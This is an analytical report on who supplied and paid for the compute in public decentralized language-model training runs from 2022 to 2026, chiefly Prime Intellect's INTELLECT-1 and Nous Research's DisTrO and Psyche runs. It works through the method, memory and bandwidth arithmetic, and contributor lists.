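# Who supplied the compute for public decentralized AI training runs, 2022 to 2026

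## What "decentralized" can mean for a training run

Decentralized AI training trains one model on machines in many places that exchange their results over the internet. The machines are usually meant to belong to many different parties. Since 2022, several companies and research groups have trained language models in roughly this way and described the results as decentralized, permissionless (anyone who meets the technical requirements may join without asking) or censorship-resistant (no single party, including a government, can easily stop the run or keep people out). The company or group that designs, launches and coordinates a run is its operator. Active operators include Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis Research and Covenant AI. Contributors supply the machines or pay for them. Operators hope to pool enough hardware to train models that otherwise only very large companies can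 afford. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimated that the field's most prominent startups had raised about $145 million.

### Why training normally happens in one building

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts these weights in small steps. At each step, the software runs a batch of text through the model, measures how wrong the predictions were, and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Software called an optimizer then uses the gradient to compute new weights. A training run is one continuous series of these steps, from starting weights to final weights, and it can take a hundred thousand steps.

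Developers train models on GPUs, processors that do many simple calculations at once. A single GPU would take far too long, so developers use data parallelism, in which each GPU or group of GPUs works on its own copy of the model with a different batch of text. They average their gradients before the next step so that the copies stay identical. This averaging is why the machines are usually in one place. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the usual arrangement as several thousand devices at one site, connected by high-bandwidth cables and exchanging gradients at every step.

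The internet is much slower than those cables. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) puts the links between servers in a data center at up to 3.2 terabits per second, and the links between the project's own scattered servers at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, roughly a thousandth of that. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, each step takes four seconds of calculation and a minute of exchange over the public internet, so the GPUs do useful work 6.25% of the time.

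### Five questions behind one word

Someone who calls a run decentralized may be answering any of five questions, and the answers need not agree.

A training run can be decentralized by *location*, meaning that its machines are spread across several sites. A run across ten data centers qualifies even if one company owns all ten. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the word both to Microsoft's and Google's plans to link their own giant sites and to the more popular idea of small data centers and individuals pooling spare machines.

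"Decentralized" can mean that the hardware used for a run has many owners. A run with many contributors may not meet this definition, since ten contributors in ten countries may all have rented from the same cloud company.

*Payment.* The hardware's owner may bear the cost, a sponsor may rent servers for the run, or the operator may pay contributors in money or crypto tokens. Renting is common enough that *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists cloud instances alongside researchers' own servers among the resources for what it calls "community-driven" training.

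*Admission* concerns who may join a run. In a whitelisted, or permissioned, run, the operator approves each participant. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Covenant-72B* that earlier runs fell short of democratized participation because they relied on whitelists.

A run can be decentralized in its *control*, which covers who chooses the data and code, who decides which submitted work enters the model, and who can stop the run. Letting anyone contribute does not by itself decentralize control, because the run may still depend on one company's server to accept the work.

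Kryś and colleagues propose distinguishing "distributed" from "decentralised" training. In distributed training, a central entity is in charge of physically distant pools of compute. They give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. In decentralised training, a community provides the pools "without a central coordinating entity". Their example is INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 2024 model.

The distinction is useful, but it uses one word for both ownership and control, and the example fits only one of the two. Kryś and colleagues sort their examples by the number of contributing parties and the number of sites, neither of which measures control. They discuss control separately, distinguishing algorithmic centralisation, in which the copies of the model synchronise through a single server, from operational centralisation, in which an organisation assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages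 the resources. They add that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, so on a strict reading, no protocol met their definition in 2025.

Dong and colleagues call multi-site training decentralized whether it is "community-driven" or "organizational". They would therefore count a large company's run across its own data centers as decentralized, while Kryś and colleagues would call it distributed. Because usage varies this much, "decentralized" conveys little unless the writer specifies in which respect. "Distributed" is the safer word when all that is known is that the machines were in several places.

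### Training with little communication

All of this became practical for larger models through low-communication training, in which the machines exchange results rarely. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, from the paper of that name by Douillard and colleagues. The participating machines, or nodes, are in most of the runs servers with eight GPUs each. One round goes as follows:

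1. Every node starts from the same copy of the weights, θ.
2. Each node trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, with an ordinary optimizer, and arrives at its own weights, θᵢ.
3. Each node computes the difference Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ and sends it out, in later versions of the method after heavy compression.
4. The system averages the differences from all k nodes, Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/k, and a second, "outer" optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights. In the simplest case the new weights are θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the step.
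5. Every node takes the new weights and the next round begins.

With H at 500, the nodes communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary data parallelism. In the example from Kryś and colleagues, the GPUs calculate for about 33 minutes between one-minute exchanges, which raises the share of time they spend calculating from 6.25% to over 97%.

The copies drift apart while they train alone, so it is not obvious that this should work. Douillard and colleagues tested it with eight workers on a model of 150 million parameters. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for a conventional run that used the same amount of data and compute and exchanged gradients at every step. Both runs continued from the same partly trained model. The largest model in the paper had only 400 million parameters, but INTELLECT-1 later used the method at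 10 billion, and Covenant-72B used a related method at 72 billion. Model quality falls as the number of nodes grows. On Epoch AI's reading of *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), going from one node to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

Nodes can also compress their updates by using fewer bits for each number, sending only the largest changes, or both. The Covenant-72B software splits the weights into chunks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes from each chunk, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That averages 14 bits for every 64 weights, about 146 times fewer than the 2,048 bits that full 32-bit numbers would take. For a model of 72 billion parameters, this shrinks an update from 288 GB to about 2 GB. The node keeps what it left out and adds it to the next round's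 difference.

### Why the method favours servers over home computers

Many people picture home computers when they hear of decentralized training. SETI@home enlisted millions of volunteers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence on their computers, and Folding@home used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. *GPT@home*, from the decentralized training startup Gensyn, explains that SETI@home could split its work into batches that volunteers' machines processed without communicating with one another. Data-parallel training can't be split into independent pieces this way, and each node must hold the entire model and a good deal of other data.

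How much more follows from an accounting that Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, set out and that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. With the Adam optimizer and the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, every parameter needs:

- 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient, both in 16-bit form;
- 4 bytes for a more exact 32-bit copy of the weight;
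- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients.

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, eight times the size of the 16-bit weights alone. A 10-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 160 GB, and a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.15 TB.

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 4090* specifications give that card, a top consumer model of its generation, 24 GB. NVIDIA's server with eight H100s, the data-center GPU in INTELLECT-1, has 640 GB, and the company's server with eight of the newer B200s has 1,440 GB by NVIDIA's specification. Dividing by 16 bytes gives the largest model that each could hold:

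| Hardware | GPU memory | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 40 billion parameters |
| Eight B200s | 1,440 GB | 90 billion parameters |

By this count, a 10-billion-parameter model would need seven RTX 4090s, and a 72-billion-parameter model would need 48. The larger model would not fit on eight H100s, but it would fit on eight B200s, the minimum that Lidin and colleagues expected of each participant.

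These figures are rough, and real systems can need more or less memory. The figures also exclude activations, the intermediate results of each calculation. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues report that activations take 60 GB for a typical batch, or about 8 GB if the software discards most of them and recomputes them when needed, which requires a third more calculation. DiLoCo and similar methods must also store some additional data, such as the shared weights from the start of the round.

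Two techniques reduce the amount of memory each GPU needs. Sharding divides the 16 bytes per parameter among several GPUs in a node, though the node as a whole must still hold all the data. The GPUs must constantly fetch pieces from one another, which suits the very fast links inside a server and hardly anything else. Offloading moves part of the data to the machine's ordinary system memory. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes a system that lets one GPU train a model ten times larger this way. A tenfold increase would raise the limit for an RTX 4090 to perhaps 15 billion parameters, which is enough in theory for INTELLECT-1 but far too little for Covenant-72B. The home machine would also need plenty of system memory and would have to keep pace with servers that each have eight faster GPUs. Jaghouar and colleagues used both techniques and justified the extra system memory by noting that modern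 GPU servers have plenty of it. NVIDIA's H100 server comes with 2 TB of system memory.

Home upload speeds also limit the size of model that participants can train. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, a ten-minute exchange without compression, with half the time set aside for receiving, is enough for a model of about 600 million parameters. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and compressed its updates to 8 bits per parameter, so each update was 10 GB. Sending one from a home would take 22 minutes, after a round of local training that took INTELLECT-1's servers 38 minutes. Covenant-72B's 2 GB update would take under five minutes to send, but each node also had to download updates from up to nineteen others. Nineteen updates total close to 40 GB, which takes ten minutes to download even at 500 megabits per second.

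(Lidin and colleagues report an average of only 70 seconds for the whole exchange, with each node limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. By the arithmetic above the upload alone would take twice that. Perhaps the limits applied to each GPU and not to each server.)

Better compression has eased the bandwidth problem a good deal, but the memory problem grows with model size. DiLoCo's designers had in mind developers who could find several small clusters more easily than one large one, not people with home computers. They wrote of "islands of devices", meaning clusters with fast connections inside and slow ones between them. Contributors with small GPUs need a different design, such as one that splits a single model across many GPUs.

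### What each kind of evidence can show

The operators' technical reports are the most direct source on who supplied the compute, since the operator sees every machine that connects. But the operators are also interested parties, companies that use such runs to attract investors and contributors. In the INTELLECT-1 report, for example, Jaghouar and colleagues, most of them at Prime Intellect, count "30 independent compute providers" and at most fourteen nodes at any one time. They thank the contributors individually, many of them only by online handle, but do not give each contributor's share in GPU-hours (one GPU in use for one hour). Their account is therefore consistent with thirty roughly equal contributions, or with two or three large ones and many small ones.

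Partner announcements have the same gap, and it is worse. They usually name the partners, because both sides gain from the publicity, but they can list a company that lent one server for a weekend alongside one that supplied most of the compute. Participation logs from volunteer projects are better on quantities, as far as the operator recorded and published them, but they track devices and user names, and one person can have several of each. Design documents and code show what a system allows, which may differ from what its operator did.

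Outsiders can check blockchain records without the operator's help, but these records show the number of accounts, not the number of participants. Lidin and colleagues found at least 70 distinct account IDs among the contributors to Covenant-72B. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an account can change owners during the run. They do not discuss the possibility that one owner held several accounts, which would make the true number smaller. An account ID also does not show where the server was, or whether the account holder owned it or rented it from a cloud company.

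## INTELLECT-1's technical report: thirty contributors and rented eight-GPU servers

Prime Intellect, a startup founded by Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann, trained INTELLECT-1 between October 10 and November 22, 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters, follows the design of Meta's Llama 3, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Jaghouar and colleagues report that the run began with 4 servers and grew to at most 14, each with eight H100s, for a peak of 112 GPUs. The servers were in up to eight data centers, in five countries on three continents.

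Prime Intellect refers to "30 independent compute providers", but no more than 14 servers ever ran at once, so at any moment more than half of the thirty had no server in the run, unless some of them shared one. The word "provider" could also mislead, because in the cloud business it means a company that rents out machines. Elsewhere Prime Intellect calls the same thirty "sponsors" and "community contributors". "Sponsors" is the most accurate of the three terms because of how people joined.

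### Contributing by renting

Prime Intellect opened the run with a public invitation. In Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1*, the launch post, the company told readers that anyone could contribute through its platform, and "later on also more easily with their own hardware". The platform is an online marketplace for GPU time. In its documentation, Prime Intellect gave the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose the INTELLECT-1 image, a ready-made package of the training software, from a list.
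2. Rent a server with eight H100 SXM5 GPUs and start the image on it. (SXM5 is the version of the H100 that mounts directly on a server's circuit board.)
3. Wait for the installation to finish.
4. Follow the server's contribution on a public dashboard.

Below these steps was a heading, "Contribute My Own Compute", with the words "Coming soon" and a link for people who wanted updates.

Contributors who followed the instructions therefore rented a server in someone else's data center rather than connecting their own machine, and the software on that server joined the run. It is harder to say who owned the server. Prime Intellect (2024) introduced the platform as a way to bring together GPUs from existing providers, "centralized and decentralized". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, a podcast interview recorded after the run, Weisser compared the company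 to Airbnb and said that it also sat on top of other marketplaces. A data-center company might therefore have leased a server to one marketplace, which offered it on Prime Intellect's, where a contributor rented it as Prime Intellect's customer and donated the time to the company's training run.

Some organisations may have joined by private arrangement. Hyperbolic, one of the contributors, sells GPU time and could have lent its own servers. Jaghouar and colleagues do not distinguish owned machines from rented ones.

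There were practical reasons to keep everyone on the same rented hardware. Every node had to hold the whole model, and Hagemann told The Cognitive Revolution that about 10 billion parameters was the most the company could fit on a node at the time. He said the need for a server with A100s or H100s was one of the limits to remove before everybody could join. In DiLoCo, the nodes also wait for one another at the end of each round, so one slow machine delays the rest. The software was also new, and Hagemann recalled that many things went wrong at first and that training sometimes stopped for a couple of hours while the team made repairs.

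The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, quoted $1.49 an hour on Prime Intellect's site for an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs costs $286 a day, or about $12,000 for 42 days. H100s may have cost more in October 2024, but the order of magnitude is probably right. A private person could afford to rent a server for a day or a week, though that costs far more than leaving a home computer on overnight.

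Contributors could still rent compute after the first run. In later instructions, Prime Intellect offered a "fully managed" option for less technical users and people without GPUs of their own.

### The names in the acknowledgements

Jaghouar and colleagues thank 26 contributors of compute. Five are recognisable organisations:

- Arcee AI, a San Francisco company that builds small language models for businesses;
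- Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models;
- SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry;
- Hyperbolic, the seller of GPU time;
- Autonolas, also known as Olas, a crypto project for AI agents.

The other 21 are mostly online handles, several of which refer to cryptocurrency. Two of them, "realtek" and "NWO", match the names of a Taiwanese chipmaker and the Dutch research council, but with so many handles on the list, the names alone are poor evidence that either organization took part.

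Individuals also contributed, apparently around twenty of them, even though the machines were in eight data centers. They seem to have paid for time on expensive machines to help train a model that Prime Intellect would give away. The acknowledgements don't show how much time the person behind each handle paid for.

The model's download page, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024), has a slightly different list of 28 "Compute Contributors". Of these, 23 match the acknowledgements apart from spelling. Three more have different names but appear in nearly the same positions, so they are probably the same people under other handles. The remaining two appear only on the download page. They are Prime Intellect, listed first, and a "Johannes" with no surname, who may or may not be Johannes Hagemann.

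Excluding Prime Intellect, the operator, leaves at most 27 independent names, though the page still gives the number as 30. The missing three may have preferred to stay anonymous. Prime Intellect's own presence matters more, because it means the company supplied part of the compute, and it doesn't say how much in either list.

In its launch post, Prime Intellect announced seven partners: the five organisations above, Akash (which runs a blockchain-based market for cloud computing) and Schelling AI. Neither Akash nor Schelling AI is on the two later lists. They may never have supplied a server, or their servers may have joined the run under another name.

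The contributors were "independent" in the sense that they were separate people and organisations, but not all of them were strangers to Prime Intellect. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, were among the investors in the $5.5 million that Prime Intellect announced in April 2024, half a year before the run. Both invested again in the round announced in Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025). They invested as individuals rather than through their companies. The technical report lists twelve authors, of whom three worked at Arcee AI and one at Hugging Face. So three of the five recognisable organisations among the contributors had some other tie to Prime Intellect. None of the contributors' handles matches a name on the investor lists, though both lists end with a reference to many others.

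When The Cognitive Revolution asked Weisser what contributors got in return, he said that so far everyone had contributed in kind and that they were "more like friends and sponsors". He gave Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis as examples and said a number of people from the internet had also joined.

### How much one company supplied

Prime Intellect had the figures that would show how evenly the contributors split the computing work. A screenshot in The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* shows a dashboard with a participant leaderboard. But the company did not include the leaderboard's totals in the technical report, the release post or the download page.

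Arcee AI reported that it contributed 8,200 hours of H100 time (Atkins, Goddard and colleagues, 2024, *Arcee AI's Role in the INTELLECT-1 Open Source Revolution*). It mentioned its later work on fine-tuning the finished model separately, so the 8,200 hours presumably went into the main run. Calculating Arcee AI's share requires an estimate of the run's total GPU-hours.

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for computing the gradient. For INTELLECT-1 that gives

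6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² operations,

which is also Epoch AI's figure. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. No training run reaches that peak. Jaghouar and colleagues measured 41.4% of it when all the nodes were in the United States and about 36% when they were on three continents. The total is then

GPU-hours = 6 × 10²² / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × utilisation × 3,600),

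or about 41,000 at the higher utilisation and 47,000 at the lower. The absolute ceiling is 113,000, which assumes that all 112 GPUs ran day and night for 42 days.

| Assumption | Total GPU-hours | Arcee AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 41.4% of peak | 41,000 | 20% |
| 36% of peak | 47,000 | 18% |
| 36 to 41.4% of peak, counting attention | 52,000 to 60,000 | 14 to 16% |
| All 112 GPUs running throughout | 113,000 | 7% |

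The ceiling is certainly too high, because the run started with only 4 nodes. The first two rows are probably too low, because the rule of six operations leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. Attention adds few operations for short passages, but INTELLECT-1 trained on passages of 8,192 tokens. By the standard formula, attention adds 12 × 42 layers × 4,096 (the width of each layer) × 8,192, or about 17 billion operations per token, to the 60 billion already counted. The third row is the better estimate if the reported utilisation includes attention, as it normally does.

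Arcee AI's 8,200 GPU-hours equal 1,025 hours on one eight-GPU server, or almost 43 days. That is close to the length of the run, so the company most likely paid for a single server from start to finish. But training can't have taken all of that time. Jaghouar and colleagues place step 74,700 about 80% of the way through, which implies about 93,000 steps in all. At 38 minutes per hundred steps, plus the exchanges in between, those take 26 to 30 days. The other two weeks or so presumably went on pauses, repairs and repeated work, and a server rented throughout would have sat idle for about a third of the time.

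On this reading, dividing the totals in the first three rows by the hours of actual training gives an average run size of eight to eleven nodes, so one server was 9 to 12% of the compute. Arcee AI's share was therefore between a tenth and a fifth, three to six times an equal share among thirty contributors.

About ten contributors of Arcee AI's size could have supplied the whole run. The other 29 must have averaged 10 to 14 days of one server each, worth $3,000 to $4,000 at $286 a day. This average gives little indication of how the compute was divided among them. Prime Intellect and the four other organisations may have supplied nearly all of it, with each individual adding a day or two, or the individuals may together have supplied half the run.

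By the same arithmetic, the rent for the entire run comes to roughly $100,000 to $130,000, about 2% of the money Prime Intellect had raised in April. Even at three times the price, the company could have paid for all the servers itself, so it probably sought contributors mainly to show that people would pool compute. Jaghouar and colleagues still planned around the contributions, choosing a training schedule that let them settle the number of tokens late, depending on how much compute people gave.

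### What distance and departures cost

How long the exchange at the end of each round took depended mostly on where the nodes were:

| Location of the nodes | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

In its launch post, Prime Intellect had expected exchanges to take less than a minute and computing to take up 98% of the time. Distance also made exchanges less predictable, and some global exchanges took twice as long as the median.

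Adding a single distant server could make the run slower, because every other node waited for the longer exchange. Ten servers in the United States, computing 95.7% of the time, do the work of 9.6 servers that never pause. With one more in Europe, the eleven servers compute 85.6% of the time and do the work of 9.4. It took a second overseas server to exceed the output of the original ten. Spreading the servers over three continents reduced the share of time they spent computing, and a company interested only in the finished model would have rented them in one country or one building.

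New servers also delayed training. A server that joined mid-run first had to copy the model's current state from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues tried letting the other servers keep training in the meantime, but the new servers' first steps then showed small jumps in error, so they paused the other servers instead. They considered this acceptable because they added nodes only "every few days". If the thirty contributors had each arrived separately, a new one would have joined every day and a half, so some probably arrived together or paid for time on a server that was already running.

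The run coped well when nodes left one at a time, but once 4 of 12 disappeared together and training became unstable, so the team resumed from a saved copy of the model. Jaghouar and colleagues do not explain the loss. Unrelated servers seldom fail in the same round, so these four may have shared a data center, a cloud company or a paying sponsor, or a software fault may have cut them off together. In the first three cases, a third of the run's compute would have depended on one party or one place.

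DiLoCo becomes less efficient as nodes are added, which also limited how many could take part. Hagemann told The Cognitive Revolution that the method scaled well to about sixteen nodes in the company's tests, and that a more truly distributed run would need hundreds or thousands.

### The case for calling it community-driven

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* concluded that large-scale training was "no longer confined to large corporations" and that "community-driven approaches" could achieve it. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that as the cost of training the best models rises, a few companies and states come to hold most of the computing power, which gives them control over AI and creates points where it can be misused. They see open-source developers as the best counterweight, but these developers lack the compute to keep up. Pooling machines from around the world could supply it.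 They cite Bitcoin as a precedent because its network grew in twelve years from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts. They argue that, with the right incentives, a pool of this kind might one day exceed any single company's facilities.

Import AI (2024), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, called INTELLECT-1 a big deal because it showed that "a disparate group of people and organizations" in different countries could train one model together.

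The Bitcoin comparison is the weak point of the argument. Bitcoin's miners bought their machines because the network paid them, whereas INTELLECT-1's contributors were unpaid, and Prime Intellect's release post listed economic incentives as future work. The run is evidence that a few dozen well-disposed parties will sponsor perhaps $100,000 worth of computing, but it did not test whether payment would attract ten thousand times as much. INTELLECT-1 was also small. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models of 2025 took about a thousand times more compute than runs of this kind. Clark worried in Import AI that people with only 100 GPUs, who are much harder to track than those with 5,000, could now train models together. But 100 GPUs is nearly INTELLECT-1's maximum and more than its average, so any one of those people could have trained this model alone.

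The term "community-driven" describes the run's funding better than it describes other aspects of its decentralization. About two dozen parties besides the operator, Prime Intellect, bore part of the cost, and no single party bore most of it unless Prime Intellect's undisclosed share was very large.

Admission was fairly open. The instructions include no application or approval step, so in principle anyone who could pay for eight H100s could join, unlike in a whitelisted run. But the only documented way to join was to rent a server through the operator's own marketplace, and there was room for only about sixteen servers. Support for contributors' own hardware was marked "Coming soon", so a university with eight idle H100s would have had to wait.

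The count of thirty sponsors is most misleading about who owned the servers. The owners were whoever supplied the marketplaces, and Jaghouar and colleagues do not name them. The servers may have belonged to three companies or to fifteen, and we can't tell which from the number of sponsors.

Prime Intellect controlled the run. Its team chose the data, changed the mixture for the last fifth of the run and decided when to go back to a saved copy of the model. The nodes communicated over a private network and reported to a central key-value store. Kryś and colleagues characterise decentralised training by its "community-driven contributions", which INTELLECT-1 had, although a company coordinated them. A contributor who disagreed with Prime Intellect's choices could stop paying for a server. They could also start their own run, using the training software, data and copies of the model from various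 stages of training that the company released, but they would have had to find the servers themselves.

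## Partner announcements and approved-node lists: GPT-JT and the Nous Research runs

Prime Intellect named the people who paid for INTELLECT-1's servers, but not the companies that owned them. For its first large run, Nous Research, an open-source AI company that started in 2022, named the companies whose machines it used but didn't say who had paid. It named no suppliers for its later runs.

### GPT-JT

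Two years before either of these runs, in November 2022, the startup Together AI released GPT-JT. It built the model by training GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the open-source group EleutherAI, on a further 3.53 billion tokens. Together AI's *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* (2022) describes four copies of the model training in parallel over 1-gigabit-per-second links. With the ordinary method, each machine would have had to communicate 633 TB, which takes about two months at that speed. Together let the copies train alone and skip exchanges at random, which cut that to 12.7 TB.

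The company said it ran all this on the "Together Research Computer" but did not identify whose GPUs those were. It thanked EleutherAI, Google Research and others for models, methods and data, but nobody for machines. The Decoder's *GPT-JT is an open source GPT-3 alternative with a decentralized approach* adds that researchers from ETH Zurich and Stanford University helped develop the model. These sources give no evidence that the universities also lent GPUs, though they may well have.

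GPT-JT would not have needed many GPUs. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/400 of INTELLECT-1's total. Sending 12.7 TB at 1 gigabit per second takes 28 hours. Together says this communication added time equal to less than half of the training time, so the machines must have computed for at least 56 hours. At that pace, all four copies of the model combined did fewer operations per second than the theoretical peak of a single H100. Together's announcement uses "decentralized" to describe the training algorithm, and one university lab could have owned every GPU in the run.

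### Five companies behind a 15-billion-parameter model

In Nous's method, DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet), nodes exchange results at every step, unlike in DiLoCo, but send very little each time. Each node keeps its own momentum, a running average of past gradients. It converts this average with the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, which packs most of the information into a few large numbers, and sends only those. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model using machines distributed across the internet* reports that in an early test the data exchanged fell from 74.4 GB to 86.8 MB. Connections of 100 megabits per second down and 10 up, which are available to many homes, might then be enough.

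In December 2024 Nous was using DisTrO to train a 15-billion-parameter model. When VentureBeat reported on the run, it was more than three-quarters complete with 57 hours left, which implies a total of at least nine and a half days at a steady pace. The hardware included H100s, and Nous's public map showed several sites in the United States and Europe. The partners were Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. The first four sell cloud computing, and Andromeda is a GPU cluster that the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up for startups.

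This is better information about ownership than exists for INTELLECT-1, but worse information about payment. The machines came from five organisations that all provide data-center GPUs to others as a business or something close to it. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* describes the company as training the model "with compute from" the five, but any paying cloud customer could write the same. Oracle might have donated the GPU time, sold it at a discount in return for publicity, or billed Nous as usual, and the other four might each have had a different arrangement.

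Nous Research did not say how much of the compute each partner supplied either. If one partner supplied most of it, that company could have ended the run by withdrawing. Nous reports that individual nodes failed with "zero impact" on training, but a partner's withdrawal would be a harder test because all of its nodes would leave at once.

VentureBeat concluded that hobbyists with consumer GPUs and home internet could "potentially" train large models using DisTrO. It also noted that Nous had yet to explore how well DisTrO worked on less specialised hardware.

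### Who could join Psyche

In January 2025 Nous announced Psyche, a network that uses the Solana blockchain to coordinate the nodes in DisTrO training runs. The company described 4090s, A100s and H100s joining together to train models in a censorship-resistant way. In the same announcement, it said it would screen the companies and people offering compute for the testnet, the trial version of the network, and that "to begin with, Testnet compute will be whitelisted". Anyone interested could contact Nous by e-mail. Nous promised to make the network permissionless "over time" but gave no date.

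Nous Research opened its testnet in May 2025. *Democratizing AI*, the launch post, described infrastructure that "allows anyone to participate" in training large models, but the first stage of its roadmap was a "permissioned testnet".

The qualification tended to get lost when others described Psyche. LambdaClass, a software company that helped to develop the network, wrote in LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that it lets people contribute idle machines "such as gaming PCs", and did not mention approval. (LambdaClass calls itself Lambda in that title, but it is not Lambda Labs, the cloud company that took part in the 2024 run. This was a partnership to write software, and it is easy to mistake for an offer of GPUs.)

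In a thread on Nous's forum, *Doing a new 5090 build what are the odds we get to …*, someone building a gaming PC around an RTX 5090 asked whether it could contribute anything meaningful. Someone, apparently from Nous, replied that the testnet was taking on groups with 64 H100s (eight servers of eight GPUs) and that smaller contributions would come later.

Sixty-four H100s is more than half of what INTELLECT-1 used at its peak. Galaxy Research's *Decentralized AI Training*, a 2025 report from the research arm of a cryptocurrency firm, puts the price of a top data-center GPU at $30,000 or more, so 64 would cost about $2 million to buy. Renting them would cost $2,300 a day at the $1.49 per GPU-hour used above for INTELLECT-1. Anyone who could rent one server could have joined Prime Intellect's run, while joining Psyche's first run required eight servers and Nous's approval.

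Dropping the approval rule would not have helped the owner of the 5090, because each node had to hold all of Psyche's first model, which had 40 billion parameters. DisTrO keeps one running average of past gradients while Adam keeps two, so it needs about 12 bytes of memory per parameter instead of 16, or 480 GB for this model. That fits on a server with eight H100s, as Nous Research pointed out, and leaves some room for activations. A 5090 has 32 GB, so holding 480 GB would take fifteen of them.

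Nous seems to have understood this from the start. In January it had called reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating answers, "the perfect place for consumer GPUs", but reinforcement learning belonged to Psyche's second phase. Its case for cheap training rested mainly on idle GPUs in data centers, where older chips lose customers as newer ones arrive. Psyche splits a run into epochs of perhaps 500 steps, and nodes can join or leave between them. A cloud company could therefore lend servers that nobody was renting and take them back when a customer wanted them. Everything known about who supplied Nous's runs fits this plan to use idle data-center GPUs, and the phase suited to gaming PCs had not begun.

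### Consilience 40B

Nous called this first model Consilience and planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens. That comes to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 80 times as many as INTELLECT-1. The company did not name any suppliers or say how many nodes it used, either when it launched the run or when it moved on from it. The five partners from 2024 may have taken part again, but their names appear only in connection with the earlier run.

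We can still estimate the run's rough size from how long it lasted and how far it got. Training probably took about three months. Psyche Foundation, the non-profit under whose name Nous's staff publish the models, lists saved copies of Consilience on its Hugging Face page dated from 15 May to 14 August 2025, followed by a series of much smaller test models.

The number of tokens has to be bracketed. Epoch AI places Consilience among runs of at most 6 × 10²³ operations, which for 40 billion parameters means no more than 2.5 trillion tokens. In Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company claimed the largest distributed pretraining run ever by both model size and dataset size. If that refers to the data actually used, the total must have exceeded INTELLECT-1's 1 trillion. Assuming H100s that worked as efficiently as INTELLECT-1's, the average number in use over 91 days is

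GPUs = 6 × 40 billion × tokens / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × utilisation × 7.9 million seconds).

| Tokens trained | Share of the plan | Average number of H100s | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 5% | 75 to 85 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 2.5 trillion | 12.5% | 185 to 215 | 2.9 to 3.4 |

The true numbers were probably somewhat higher, since the formula leaves out attention and idle time. Even so, two to four groups of the size Nous was asking for could have supplied all the compute for Consilience. Renting all the GPU time at $1.49 an hour would have cost between $240,000 and $700,000. That is several times INTELLECT-1's bill, but one well-funded company could still pay it.

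At this pace, the full 20 trillion tokens would have taken between two and five years. Either Nous expected many more suppliers to join than did, or it never meant to finish. Nous's own explanation was that the run had shown training at this scale works over the internet, and the company now wanted to make better models, "moving from provability to performance". Galaxy Research describes several sudden jumps in error during the run, after which Nous's team went back to a saved copy of the model and added a safeguard that skips abnormal updates.

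### The mining pool and the unused rewards

People without 64 H100s may have had another way to take part. Users of Nous's forum mentioned a "mining pool" for Psyche, and one said it had filled up quite quickly. In cryptocurrency, a mining pool is a group whose members combine small contributions and share the reward. Psyche's pool apparently collected money, which would explain why it was full while the network needed ten times as many machines as it had.

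How the mining pool worked is unclear, and seems to have been unclear even to some people interested in it. In *Mining Pool Contributions*, arcenio (2025) answered another user's question with "I think so", based on something a team member had written a few days earlier. The discussion does not show how much the pool raised, what it bought or what members got in return. If it bought GPU time, it added many people who paid for the run but no owners of hardware. Its members would then have been sponsors, like most of INTELLECT-1's contributors, but with less say, because whoever managed the pool would have chosen the servers.

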